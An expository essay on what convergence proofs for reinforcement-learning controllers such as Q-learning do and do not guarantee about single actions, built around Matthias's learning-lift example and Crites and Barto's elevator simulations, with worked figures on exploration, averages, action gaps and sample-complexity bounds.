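# Convergence proofs and the predictability of learned control behaviour

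## What a convergence proof states

A learning controller is a program that runs a piece of equipment and adjusts its own rule of operation using the results of its past actions. Mathematicians have convergence proofs for some of these programs. A convergence proof shows that, under listed conditions, the program's estimates or behaviour approach the best possible ones as time increases without limit. Such proofs exist in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Control engineers have related proofs for controllers that tune themselves to a machine whose properties are only partly known. It is much less clear what one can conclude from such a proof about a single action in a single situation.

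Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a lift in an office tower that learns to cut waiting times by adapting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. Matthias granted that a mathematician might be able to prove that the lift's algorithm eventually reaches the minimum overall waiting time. Such a proof might carry no information about the half-hour wait, or it might determine what the lift will do in that situation once enough time has passed. A third view is that the proof is of the wrong kind, because anyone who cares about single waits needs a guarantee that holds at every moment. Choosing between these views requires a close reading of an actual theorem, and the best known is the one for an algorithm called Q-learning.

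### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the chances of each new state depend only on the current state and action. *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Crites and Barto, 1995) applies this description to a simulated building with ten storeys and four lift cars. The state includes the buttons pressed and the position and direction of each car. A moving car can either stop at the next floor or carry on past it. Even a rough count of buttons and positions gives 2¹⁸ × 2⁴⁰ × 18⁴ states, or about 3 × 10²².

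A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each state. Policies are usually compared by their expected total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one received now. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the estimates equal the true action values, the greedy policy is optimal.

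"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward that somebody chose. Crites and Barto considered the average wait, the wait plus the travel time, and the share of passengers who wait more than a minute. They chose the sum of squared waits because it keeps waits low while encouraging fair service. The choice matters because a controller can learn successfully and have a lower average wait than another, yet serve the unluckiest passengers worse. In one test, with traffic going both up and down, their two learned controllers had an average wait of 16.9 seconds, against 17.9 for the best conventional controller on that measure. But about 1.4% to 1.5% of the learned controllers' passengers waited over a minute, against 0.5% under the conventional one. Crites and Barto had trained the learned controllers on downward traffic only.

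A learner starts without the true values, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Its behaviour policy is the one it follows while learning, including these exploratory actions, and can differ from the greedy policy for as long as learning lasts.

### The Q-learning theorem

Watkins described Q-learning in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full convergence proof. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes that one entry and leaves the rest alone:

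new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q in state s′) ]

The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate. If the old entry is 10, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the bracket is 11.8 and the entry moves from 10 to 10.18. The learning process does not require the probabilities that govern the building.

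The theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the chances of each next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action.
- Rewards stay within some fixed bound, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The learner stores its estimates in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each pair.
- Over an endless run, it tries every action in every state infinitely often.
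- For each pair, the step sizes at its successive tries lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

If all of these hold, then with probability 1 every entry Q(s, a) converges to the true action value Q*(s, a).

Watkins and Dayan conceded that trying every action in every state infinitely often may seem a strong requirement, but they argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. This seems right, because a learner that abandons an action after finitely many tries may have done so through bad luck. The look-up table matters too, because Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the estimates are stored in other ways.

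The two conditions require step sizes to shrink, but not too quickly. The infinite sum lets the learner move away from its starting values, however bad they are. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that it also forces infinitely many visits to each pair, since a finite number of steps no larger than 1 cannot add up to infinity. The finite sum of squares limits the noise. Each update adds random error in proportion to the step size α, so the variance of that error is proportional to α², and a finite total means that the combined variance of all future errors shrinks to zero. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... satisfy both conditions because their sum grows without limit, while their squares add up to about 1.64. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second condition, and where outcomes are random the estimates never stop fluctuating.

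### Why the theorem holds

If all the probabilities were known, the learner could replace every entry at once with the exact average reward plus γ times the expected best value in the next state. This update is called the Bellman optimality operator. Suppose it is applied to two tables that differ by at most d in any entry. The average rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel. The best values in each next state differ by at most d, because changing every entry by at most d cannot change the largest by more than d. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the updated tables differ by at most γd.

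An operation that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. A contraction of this kind leaves exactly one table unchanged, here Q*, and each application moves every other table closer to it. With γ = 0.9, 44 exact updates reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its initial value. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows in a few lines that the update for the values of a fixed policy is also a contraction.

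The learner sees one reward and one next state, whereas the exact update would use averages over all of them. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) describe each sampled update as an exact step plus a disturbance whose mean is zero, and the disturbances average out over time. The tool for showing this is the Robbins–Monro theorem of 1951, along with its later, stronger versions. It concerns a number X that repeatedly moves a fraction β of the way towards a noisy reading. If the readings are bounded and share the same mean, and the fractions meet the two step-size conditions, X converges to that mean with probability 1. Q-learning is harder because its readings depend on other entries of the table, which are themselves still wrong. The contraction limits the error passed on to at most γ times the largest error in the table, so errors cannot keep reinforcing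 each other.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof takes a different approach, using an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of the learner's experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card that records that action in that state. With probability α, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records, and continues with the cards below it. Otherwise, the player discards the card and keeps searching. The game's optimal action values are exactly the entries in the learner's current table. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the table approaches Q*.

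Chang and Bansal study problems in which the controller must reach a target and the delay does not matter. This amounts to setting γ = 1, so the argument above fails, because its contraction depends on γ being less than 1. Their algorithm is nearly the same as Q-learning, but they needed a new proof. The proof measures errors in units weighted by the expected time until the run ends, and it requires that there is no region where the controller could wander forever without finishing.

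### Reading the conclusion slowly

Convergence with probability 1 means that, for any accuracy ε > 0, almost every endless run has a time N after which all the entries stay within ε of their true values. N is random, so two identical lifts in identical buildings can have different Ns because different passengers happen to arrive. The theorem gives no formula for N and no test an owner could use to tell that N has passed.

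The theorem does little to constrain the table's contents in the near future. If a learner's whole table were overwritten with arbitrary numbers after a million updates, the theorem would still apply to the rest of the run, because it allows any starting values and the remaining step sizes still have an infinite sum. The eventual limit is therefore compatible with any table contents over the first million or even billion updates.

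The conclusion also concerns the table, whereas passengers are affected by the controller's actions. Chang and Bansal define an asymptotic guarantee in terms of policies, under which the value of the learned policy from the initial state approaches the best achievable value with probability 1. Their algorithm, like many others, picks actions by an "ε-greedy" rule, which takes a random action with some small probability (also written ε, but unrelated to the accuracy above) and the greedy action otherwise. The condition of infinitely many tries allows exploration to become rarer but never to stop permanently. If the exploration rate stays constant, the behaviour policy never becomes optimal, even though the table does.

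Continuing to make some choices at random can noticeably reduce a learner's reward. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) tested learners on a queueing problem in which a controller accepts or rejects customers of different priority for ten servers. The learners made a tenth of their choices at random throughout. Their reward per step typically levelled off at around 2.6, compared with a best possible reward close to 2.7.

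### Two actions, worked through

The smallest possible example has one state and two actions. The first action is worth 1.0 on average and the second 0.9. Each reward varies around its average with a normal (Gaussian) distribution of standard deviation 1, and nothing happens afterwards, so there is no future to discount. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the Q-learning estimate of each action is simply the mean of the rewards seen so far. (Gaussian rewards have no bound, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not strictly cover this case, but the law of large numbers gives the same conclusion.)

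After n tries of each action, the difference between the two estimates has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √(2/n). For n = 10 the standard deviation is about 0.45, which swamps the difference. The probability that the worse action has the higher estimate is as follows:

| Tries of each action | Probability that the greedy policy picks the worse action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 24% |
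| 1,000 | 1.3% |

The learner in all three rows converges with probability 1, but after ten tries of each action its greedy choice is not much better than chance.

Convergence also means that the better action eventually takes the lead for good, which is a stronger condition than leading at one moment. In roughly one run in forty, the worse action leads at the thousandth try or retakes the lead later. The worse action leads in an average of about 100 rounds per run. The number is always finite, but some runs have almost no such rounds and others have many hundreds, and the convergence result doesn't show which sort of run is under way.

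The figures depend heavily on the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and next-best actions in a state. If the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, every row needs a hundred times as many tries, so the 41% figure applies at 1,000 tries and the 1.3% figure at 100,000. The calculation was possible only because the example specified the gap and the noise level, which are not given for a lift controller.

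### Other kinds of guarantee

The Q-learning theorem is an asymptotic guarantee, so it applies only in the limit as time goes to infinity, not at any finite time. Several other guarantees exist, some of them stronger, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

A rate of convergence also describes how fast the error shrinks. In the two-action example, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The rate often includes an unknown constant factor, in which case we can use it to work out how much longer the next improvement will take, but not how large the error is now.

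A finite-sample guarantee goes further and specifies the accuracy that will be reached, with a stated probability, after a stated amount of data. The last row of the table above is one, but applying it requires knowing the gap and the noise. Such requirements are a recurring problem. Chang and Bansal note that finite-sample guarantees are in general impossible for tasks written as logical specifications ("always avoid this, eventually reach that"). Those that exist for restricted classes depend on quantities nobody can observe, such as the smallest transition probability in the system. They conclude that an asymptotic guarantee is close to the best one can hope for on such tasks.

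Regret is the total reward a learner loses over a period compared with an optimal policy. In the example, each choice of the worse action adds 0.1 to the expected regret. If total regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step goes to zero. A bound on regret limits the sum of the losses, so no single loss can exceed the bound, but it does not determine when the losses occur or how large each one is.

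Stability describes where a system goes, without reference to reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as stable around a target state if paths that start near the target stay near it, and as asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases along the system's path. Unlike a limit, this condition constrains the system from the first moment, so if the energy starts at 5, it never rises above 5.

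Adaptive control changes a controller's parameters during operation to suit a system that is not fully known, and its main concern is stability. Vernade and colleagues trace the field to the 1960s, when engineers in aerospace and manufacturing needed controllers that kept working as the dynamics of an aircraft or a plant changed. In one classic design, the engineer specifies a reference model of how the system should respond, and the controller adjusts itself to reduce the tracking error, which is the difference between the actual response and the intended one. Much of the field's theoretical work involves finding Lyapunov functions for such designs. Practitioners also consider the transient, the behaviour of a system before it settles, which is usually what someone waiting for a lift experiences.

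### Errors in proofs, and proofs checked by machine

All of this assumes that the proofs are right, and some published convergence proofs have been wrong. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Degris, White and Sutton (2012) presented a method for learning one policy from data gathered under another, and a proof that it converges. In a later erratum, they acknowledged two mistakes. First, the method follows an approximate gradient, which is supposed to be a direction of improvement. This is not the gradient of any quantity, so it is unclear whether the method has stable points to settle at. Second, they gave a faulty proof of a claim about how the method's resting points relate to those of the true objective. The erratum limits the results to policies stored as tables. Wan and colleagues report an incorrect convergence proof in a 2016 paper by Yang and co-authors on a problem both groups studied.

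Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, collects these cases and adds a well-established textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Zhang describes the 2012 paper in harsher terms than its erratum uses, calling one major result "entirely wrong". Zhang also reports further gaps that only specialists know about.

Zhang's remedy, completed in November 2025, was to prove Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem differs slightly from the 1992 version. The learner follows a fixed behaviour policy under which it can reach any state-action pair from any other and does not revisit pairs in a rigid cycle, so the theorem need not separately assume that every pair is tried infinitely often. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. The same t applies to the whole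 table, whereas older proofs counted visits to each pair separately, which practitioners rarely do. The lower limit of 2/3 is a by-product of the method of proof. Zhang uses a familiar argument, taking a squared distance between the table and Q* as a Lyapunov function and showing that, on average, it shrinks by a fraction proportional to the step size, apart from an error proportional to the step size squared.

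Zhang's Lean proof puts the core result beyond reasonable doubt, but only for a fixed behaviour policy. A lift that learns in use chooses its actions from its current estimates, so its behaviour policy keeps changing. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows for that, but Zhang lists it among the harder cases still to formalise. Lean also cannot check whether an actual building satisfies the theorem's conditions.

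The work took three months part-time, with language models as tutors and search engines. About a tenth of the code, some 1,000 lines, went on a single formula for an average that a human reader would accept at a glance. Zhang judged at the time that language models could not have done the project alone, but that judgement soon became outdated. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a fully automated system of language-model agents that starts from a published algorithm, theorem and proof in the neighbouring field of stochastic optimisation and builds the Lean version, including any missing background theory. Formalising also reveals gaps that readers had missed. Yuanhe Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) found unstated assumptions and missing details in the standard textbooks when they put a large part of statistical learning theory into Lean for *AI4SLT*.

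## The case that an eventual optimum says nothing about a single action

Matthias did not need to find a fault in any proof. He argued that even a maker who has one cannot predict or control what the lift does in a particular situation. (He went on to infer that nobody can fairly answer for the result, which is a separate and disputed step.) His reasons amount to four claims:

- A learner makes errors before it has converged.
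- Learning works by trial and error, so the trials go on for as long as the learning does.
- The quantity that converges is overall waiting time, an average over many passengers.
- Once the lift is in service, the building's traffic reshapes its policy, out of the manufacturer's hands.

Matthias's main example is a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, and when it ends they should stop. Matthias thought that only a system that learns in the building could do this. Since it learns by trial and error, he concluded that "errors are unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system". A designer has to permit them, because removing them would also remove the learning.

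Matthias also argued that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance, this does not guarantee against errors by the machine. He could have added that a lift's performance is itself an average over its passengers, so we could not infer one passenger's wait even if we knew that their lift was among the 97%.

### Exploration without end

The claim about trial and error is more serious than the point about errors before convergence, which may seem temporary. Watkins and Dayan's Q-learning theorem supports this claim better than Matthias noticed. The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action endlessly, so a learner that gets all its experience from carrying passengers has to go on taking inferior actions for ever. An owner cannot cite the theorem as evidence that the odd actions will stop, because it does not cover a learner that stops taking them.

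Exploratory actions can become very rare, however. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that a learner can explore at the nth visit to a state with probability c/n, where c is a constant below 1, and still try everything infinitely often while its behaviour approaches an optimal policy. If c is just under 1, the expected number of explorations in a million visits is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000, or about 14. The next 999 million visits add only about seven more. Where the only choice is to stop or carry on, about half of these explorations will match the greedy action anyway, because an exploring learner picks at random from all the actions.

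But the explorations never run out. The chance of getting from visit m to visit 2m without exploring is

m/(m + 1) × (m + 1)/(m + 2) × ... × (2m − 1)/(2m) = 1/2

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After a thousand visits or a billion, there is an even chance of another exploration before the number of visits doubles. A rule that explores with probability 1/n² does fade out for good, after fewer than two explorations on average, and for that reason it fails the theorem's condition.

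The figure of 14 is also for a single state. If a million decisions are spread evenly over a thousand states, each state gets a thousand visits and the lift explores about 7,500 times in total.

Even so, exploration at these rates is unlikely to leave an executive waiting for half an hour. In Crites and Barto's simulated building, a car takes 1.45 seconds to travel one floor and about 7 seconds to make a stop, so four cars would have dozens of chances to collect a waiting passenger in that time. To cause such a wait, rare random choices would have to send car after car past the same floor. More likely causes are a wrong estimate, which produces the same mistake every time, or cars that arrive full.

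Endless exploration matters more where one action can do serious damage, and it can even change which action is best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which has an action with a very large penalty. For a controller that never explores, the best choice in the neighbouring state is to move towards the dangerous one, because moving there is worth 75.8 and keeping away is worth 74.9. If half of the controller's actions are exploratory, it takes the penalised action too often, and keeping away becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. Someone who knew this environment completely would still need to know the exploration rate to work out the best action.

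### What an average permits

Suppose that the lift never explores and has reached the exact minimum average wait. If one passenger in 10,000 waits half an hour, that adds 1,800/10,000 = 0.18 seconds to the mean. In *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998), the best learned controller had a mean wait of 14.7 seconds in downward traffic, compared with 15.1 seconds for the best of eight conventional controllers. With an extra half-hour wait in every 10,000 trips, the learned controller would still have had the lower mean. The share of its passengers who waited more than a minute would have risen only from 0.07% to 0.08%, because that measure treats a half-hour wait the same as one of 61 seconds.

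The mean squared wait, which Crites and Barto actually used, is far more sensitive to a rare long wait. One half-hour wait in 10,000 trips would add 324 to it, since 1,800 seconds squared is 3.24 million. That would have doubled the learned controller's score of 313 and dropped it from first place to behind six of the eight conventional controllers. One such wait in a million trips would add only about 3, which is less than the margin of error of 5.3 they report. Squaring means a long wait must be rarer before its effect is too small to detect, but this happens with any average if the wait is rare enough.

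Averages carry some information about single waits. The arrival rates in the simulation imply roughly 23,000 passengers over the 30 hours of testing. With that many passengers, a mean wait of 14.7 seconds and a mean square of 313, nobody can have waited more than about 25 minutes, because a longer wait would push the mean square above 313 even if all the other waits were identical. This narrowly rules out the half-hour wait. The limit rises with the number of passengers, and over a million passengers the same two averages would allow a wait of more than two and a half hours. Crites and Barto do not report the longest wait.

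### Guarantees with a stated probability

*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines one of the best-known finite-sample guarantees, "probably approximately correct" learning, which might seem to answer Matthias. It applies to learners that infer a rule from labelled examples. The user picks an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. Using a reasonable amount of computation, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs in at most a fraction ε of cases. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs produce a rule that errs in no more than one case in a thousand.

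Marino and Tamburrini objected that a guarantee limiting how often a learned controller errs does not rule out disastrous errors. For example, a guarantee might be that in 95% of training runs, the controller will make at most one wrong decision in a thousand. Two lift controllers that each err at that rate would both meet it, even if a wrong decision delays somebody by ten seconds with one and by half an hour with the other. The guarantee also sets no limit on the error rate in the remaining 5% of training runs.

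The objection is weaker against reinforcement learning, where the reward assigns a penalty to each error. An action whose value is close to the best available cannot have a high chance of a heavily penalised result that the best action would avoid. But an action's value is an expectation over everything that might happen next, so the actual outcome can be much worse.

Marino and Tamburrini also worried about the assumptions behind the guarantee. The training examples must be free of errors, and at least one rule among those the learner can consider must be close to the right one. It is hard to see how anyone could check this for a machine that learns to recognise tigers from photographs, because nobody can write down the right rule. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) extended the point to robots, including those that use reinforcement learning.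 They argued that successful learning depends on background hypotheses about the environment that remain conjectures, and that this limits anyone's ability to predict and control what the robot does. In the lift's case, the Q-learning theorem assumes that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, but a conference on the 34th floor could make that false for a week.

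If unproved assumptions made a learning lift unpredictable, as this argument implies, they would make every other machine unpredictable too. The designers of an ordinary lift also assume that tomorrow's cables will behave like the ones they tested. Marino and Tamburrini themselves suggested that justifying such assumptions is as hard as justifying scientists' inductive inferences. A more modest conclusion seems right, namely that a convergence proof is only as good as the evidence for its conditions. Learning controllers may well depend on more such conditions than ordinary machines do, and on less well-tested ones.

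### Convergence or learning in use?

Much of Matthias's case does not depend on convergence theorems. Another of his examples is a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and later drives into a hole because of what it has learned. The programmer could not have predicted this, because the relevant data did not exist until the rover reached Mars. The same is true of a lift whose policy depends on traffic after the sale. The difficulty comes from learning that continues after the system has gone into service, and it arises whether or not the learner converges.

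The theorem allows errors before convergence and requires endless exploration, but these affect passengers only if the learner gets its experience from serving them. Watkins and Dayan point out that the steps of experience in their theorem don't have to form a continuous sequence, so a simulator could supply them. The exploration would still have to go on for ever, but it would take place in the simulator.

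Lift engineers had tried something similar by the early 1990s. Crites and Barto describe a system by Tobita, Fujino and co-workers that collects traffic statistics in service, tests new settings in a built-in simulator, and then runs the lifts with the best ones. The system adapts to its building without experimenting on passengers. It may still make errors if the simulator misrepresents the traffic, but these are not the trial-and-error mistakes that Matthias thought unavoidable.

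Matthias's lift also probably can't have both the proof and the adaptability he says it needs. Singh and colleagues note that a learner adapts more slowly as its exploration fades. Shrinking step sizes have the same effect. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an estimate after a thousand visits is roughly the mean of a thousand old results. If the true value then changes, the estimate needs another thousand visits to move halfway to the new one, and the conference may have ended by then. To follow changes from week to week, the lift must keep its steps large, and then Watkins and Dayan's theorem doesn't apply. This conflict makes it harder for a manufacturer to rely on a proof, but it also makes the lift a poor example of what a valid proof implies.

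The claim about averages, by contrast, holds for a policy that is exactly optimal and never changes again, and equally for a conventional controller that engineers designed to keep the average low. It shows that an optimal lift may leave someone waiting for half an hour. Matthias's argument also requires the wait to be unpredictable, which the claim does not show, because an engineer with the finished policy can check what it does in a given state.

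### A learning lift in simulation

Unlike the lift that Matthias imagined, Crites and Barto's controller stopped learning before it was tested. In their best version, each of the four cars had its own learner, with a small neural network that estimated the values of stopping at the next floor and carrying on. The learners chose almost at random at first and explored less and less over 60,000 simulated hours, or nearly seven years of lift operation, which took four days to compute. Crites and Barto then froze the networks and measured how long passengers waited under the frozen policy. For a real building, they recommended training in simulation first, partly because the controller would perform poorly early on, and suggested that actual experience could be used for fine-tuning.

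Their shorter training runs indicate how poorly a partly trained controller can perform. After 950 hours, or about 40 days, the mean wait was 19.3 seconds and 1.69% of passengers waited more than a minute, about 24 times the share after the full 60,000 hours. A run of 15,000 hours ended with a slightly longer mean wait than one of 7,500, but this may be chance because there was only one run of each length.

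Crites and Barto made some single actions certain from the start by building them in as rules. An elevator car could not pass a floor where one of its riders wanted to get off, and could not turn round until it had served all its riders in its current direction. No such rule covered people waiting in the hall, so a car could pass them.

No convergence proof covered this controller. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires a look-up table, and the learners used neural networks. Each learner's environment also included three others whose behaviour kept changing, and no learner could observe how many people were waiting on a floor. Crites and Barto wrote that theoretical results for teams of this kind were still needed. Training sometimes diverged, with the numbers inside the networks growing without limit. A step size of 0.01 suited untrained networks at 700 passengers an hour but consistently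 caused divergence at 1,900.

The exploration also faded too quickly. A "temperature" controlled the amount of exploration, and Crites and Barto lowered it exponentially to about 1/1,800 of its starting value before stopping altogether. Singh and colleagues later proved that a much slower schedule is sufficient for this type of exploration. Under that schedule, if the gaps between the estimated values stay the same, the temperature falls by a factor of only six between the tenth visit to a state and the millionth. Nobody knew the optimal policy for the building either, so there was no way to tell how far 14.7 seconds was from the best possible.

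The strongest evidence for Matthias's side in these experiments is a comparison of the four networks. Over one simulated hour with 573 decisions, Crites and Barto recorded which action each network would choose. All four agreed on 505 decisions, split three to one on 47 and split evenly on 21. The action therefore depended on which network was in charge for about one decision in eight, even though the networks had learned in the same building over the same period and each did almost as well as the full team when it controlled all four cars alone.

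Crites and Barto concluded that the networks disagreed about decisions that mattered little, because letting them vote and breaking ties at random hardly changed the results. That is plausible for the averages, but the networks differed in how often passengers had long waits. Three of them had the same mean wait, 15.0 seconds, when each ran the whole building, but 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.26% of their passengers waited more than a minute.

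## The case that convergence does fix single actions, given time

Crites and Barto's four networks disagreed about one decision in eight, but no theorem covered them. For a learner that meets the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, a learning theorist can tell Matthias that, from some moment on, the greedy policy will always pick a best action in every state. If the lift follows that policy, its response to a call from the 34th floor then depends on the building and the chosen reward, and no longer on which passengers happened to arrive while it was learning.

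### From values to actions

The argument relies on the action gap. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10 and the next best is worth 9, so the gap is 1. If every estimate in that state is off by less than 0.5, the best action's estimate is above 9.5 and all the others are below 9.5. The greedy policy therefore picks the best action.

In general, let a* be the best action in state s, b any other action and Δ the gap. If every estimate Q in that state is within less than Δ/2 of the true value Q*, then

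Q(s, a*) > Q*(s, a*) − Δ/2 ≥ Q*(s, b) + Δ/2 > Q(s, b)

The middle step holds because a* is worth at least Δ more than b. The argument requires errors smaller than half the gap, since errors of exactly 0.5 in opposite directions would put both estimates in the example at 9.5. Larger errors can still leave the best action ahead, as when both estimates are 3 too high.

The Q-learning theorem implies that all estimates eventually stay within any chosen distance of the true values. A finite table has finitely many gaps between action values, so one is the smallest above zero. Once every estimate stays within less than half that gap of its true value, the greedy action is optimal in every state from then on. Chang and Bansal use this argument to show that their learner's greedy policy becomes exactly optimal after a finite time, with probability 1.

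They also stress that this conclusion does not extend to everything the learner does. The estimates get ever closer to the true values but may never equal them. The greedy policy does reach the optimum, because it can take only finitely many forms. The behaviour policy never reaches it if the exploration rate is fixed. For example, a lift that chooses at random between stopping and carrying on in 10% of its decisions will keep taking the worse action in 5% of them. Someone who knew the best action could still predict each decision with 95% confidence, and that confidence would approach 100% under a schedule like Singh and colleagues', where exploration fades.

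### Ties and tiny gaps

When two actions tie for best, the argument rules out the others but doesn't determine which of the two the policy will choose. Chang and Bansal call such ties harmless, which is true for the reward but not for predicting the action. Suppose a learner keeps trying two actions that are both worth 1.0 on average, with noisy rewards. The difference between their total rewards is a random walk with no drift, so each action takes the lead infinitely often. The greedy policy therefore keeps switching between them, even though it is optimal throughout.

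Two actions with equal value can also differ greatly for passengers. Suppose the controller minimises the mean squared wait, as Crites and Barto's did. One action always makes the passenger wait 30 seconds. Another makes the passenger wait half an hour once in 3,600 times, and not at all otherwise. Both have a mean squared wait of 900, so convergence doesn't determine which one the lift will choose.

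Without discounting, ties can even make a greedy policy fail. For example, a lift whose only goal is to reach a passenger eventually might be able to go now or stay for one more step. Both actions have a value of 1, because a lift that stays can still go later. A greedy policy may therefore choose to stay every time and never reach the passenger, although each action is optimal on its own. Chang and Bansal's ban on endless wandering excludes such cases. Discounting also removes this tie, because each step of delay lowers the value.

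Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, calculated how close two policies can be in value without being equal. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are all multiples of a tenth, the minimum gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸. Few real problems will come near this worst case, but it means that a finite time can be extremely long.

When two actions differ only slightly in value, choosing the worse one barely reduces expected reward. The theorist can therefore reply that it hardly matters if the learner takes a million years to correct the mistake. But the example of the 30-second wait works equally well when the two actions differ slightly in value, so a mistake that matters little on average may still strand the executive.

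### How long it takes

The lemma turns a finite-sample guarantee about values into one about actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the current bound for Q-learning. Their learner has a simulator, and in each round it draws one sample for every state-action pair and updates the whole table. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With S states and A actions, the number of samples that suffices to bring every estimate within ε of its true value, with high probability, is of the order of

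S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

if we ignore constants and logarithms. For 1,000 state-action pairs, a discount factor of 0.99 and an action gap of 1, the lemma requires ε to be just under 0.5, so dividing by ε² multiplies the total by about 4. Dividing by (1 − γ)⁴ multiplies it by 10⁸. The result is 4 × 10¹¹ samples, or 400 million for each pair. The discount factor has a huge effect:

| Discount factor | Action gap | Samples for 1,000 pairs |
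|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 0.999 | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

At the rate in Crites and Barto's simulation, 573 decisions an hour, a single building would take about 80,000 years to supply 4 × 10¹¹ samples. A simulator that produced a million samples a second would take less than five days.

The constants and logarithms are too large to ignore if the aim is a certificate. For a run of this length and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithms in the theorem multiply the total by more than four million. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the fast simulator would need more than 50,000 years. A problem with 1,000 pairs is also very small compared with Crites and Barto's building, which had about 10²² states.

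For plain Q-learning, a better proof could not remove the figure's dependence on the discount factor. Chen and colleagues describe an environment with only four states and two actions where the error shrinks no faster than the (1 − γ)⁴ in the formula implies, apart from logarithms. A common explanation is that Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the higher estimate averages about 10.6, and the update passes this excess on to other states. A learner that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them needs less data by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in the main example.

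These are worst cases, and a greedy policy may become optimal long before anyone can prove it. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a learner that works in stages, each with a stricter accuracy target than the last. On nine benchmarks, its policy typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of these, based on the dining philosophers problem, the learner's upper and lower bounds on the value began to close only around stage 16. But this benchmark may be too easy to show much. Chang and Bansal's explanation of their own results on it seems to imply that every run eventually reaches the goal whatever the controller does, in which case every policy would be optimal.

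Estimates can also take far longer to converge than the size of a problem suggests. Chang and Bansal ran two versions of their algorithm on a benchmark with 714 state-action pairs, in which the goal is at least 76 steps from the start. After 280 million samples, the plain version estimated the probability of success at about 0, although the true value was 1. The other version makes the same kind of update but works backwards from the end of each run, and it was exact within 215 samples. Both versions are proven to converge to the same values, so a convergence proof alone is little guide to speed. The plain version is slower because it moves a correction back by only one state per run and averages it with all the earlier, wrong targets, so the time needed grows exponentially with the distance to the goal. Here too every run reached the goal, so the error probably did no harm to the policy.

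### What the learner has to know

To use Chen and colleagues' bound, an engineer must know the number of states and actions and the range of the rewards, and must fix the length of the run in advance because the step sizes depend on it. The simulator must also match the building's true probabilities. These conditions can all be met in principle.

The action gap is harder to obtain because it depends on the true action values, which the learner is still estimating. So the engineer cannot normally say in advance how long the learner must run before its action in a given state is certain to be right.

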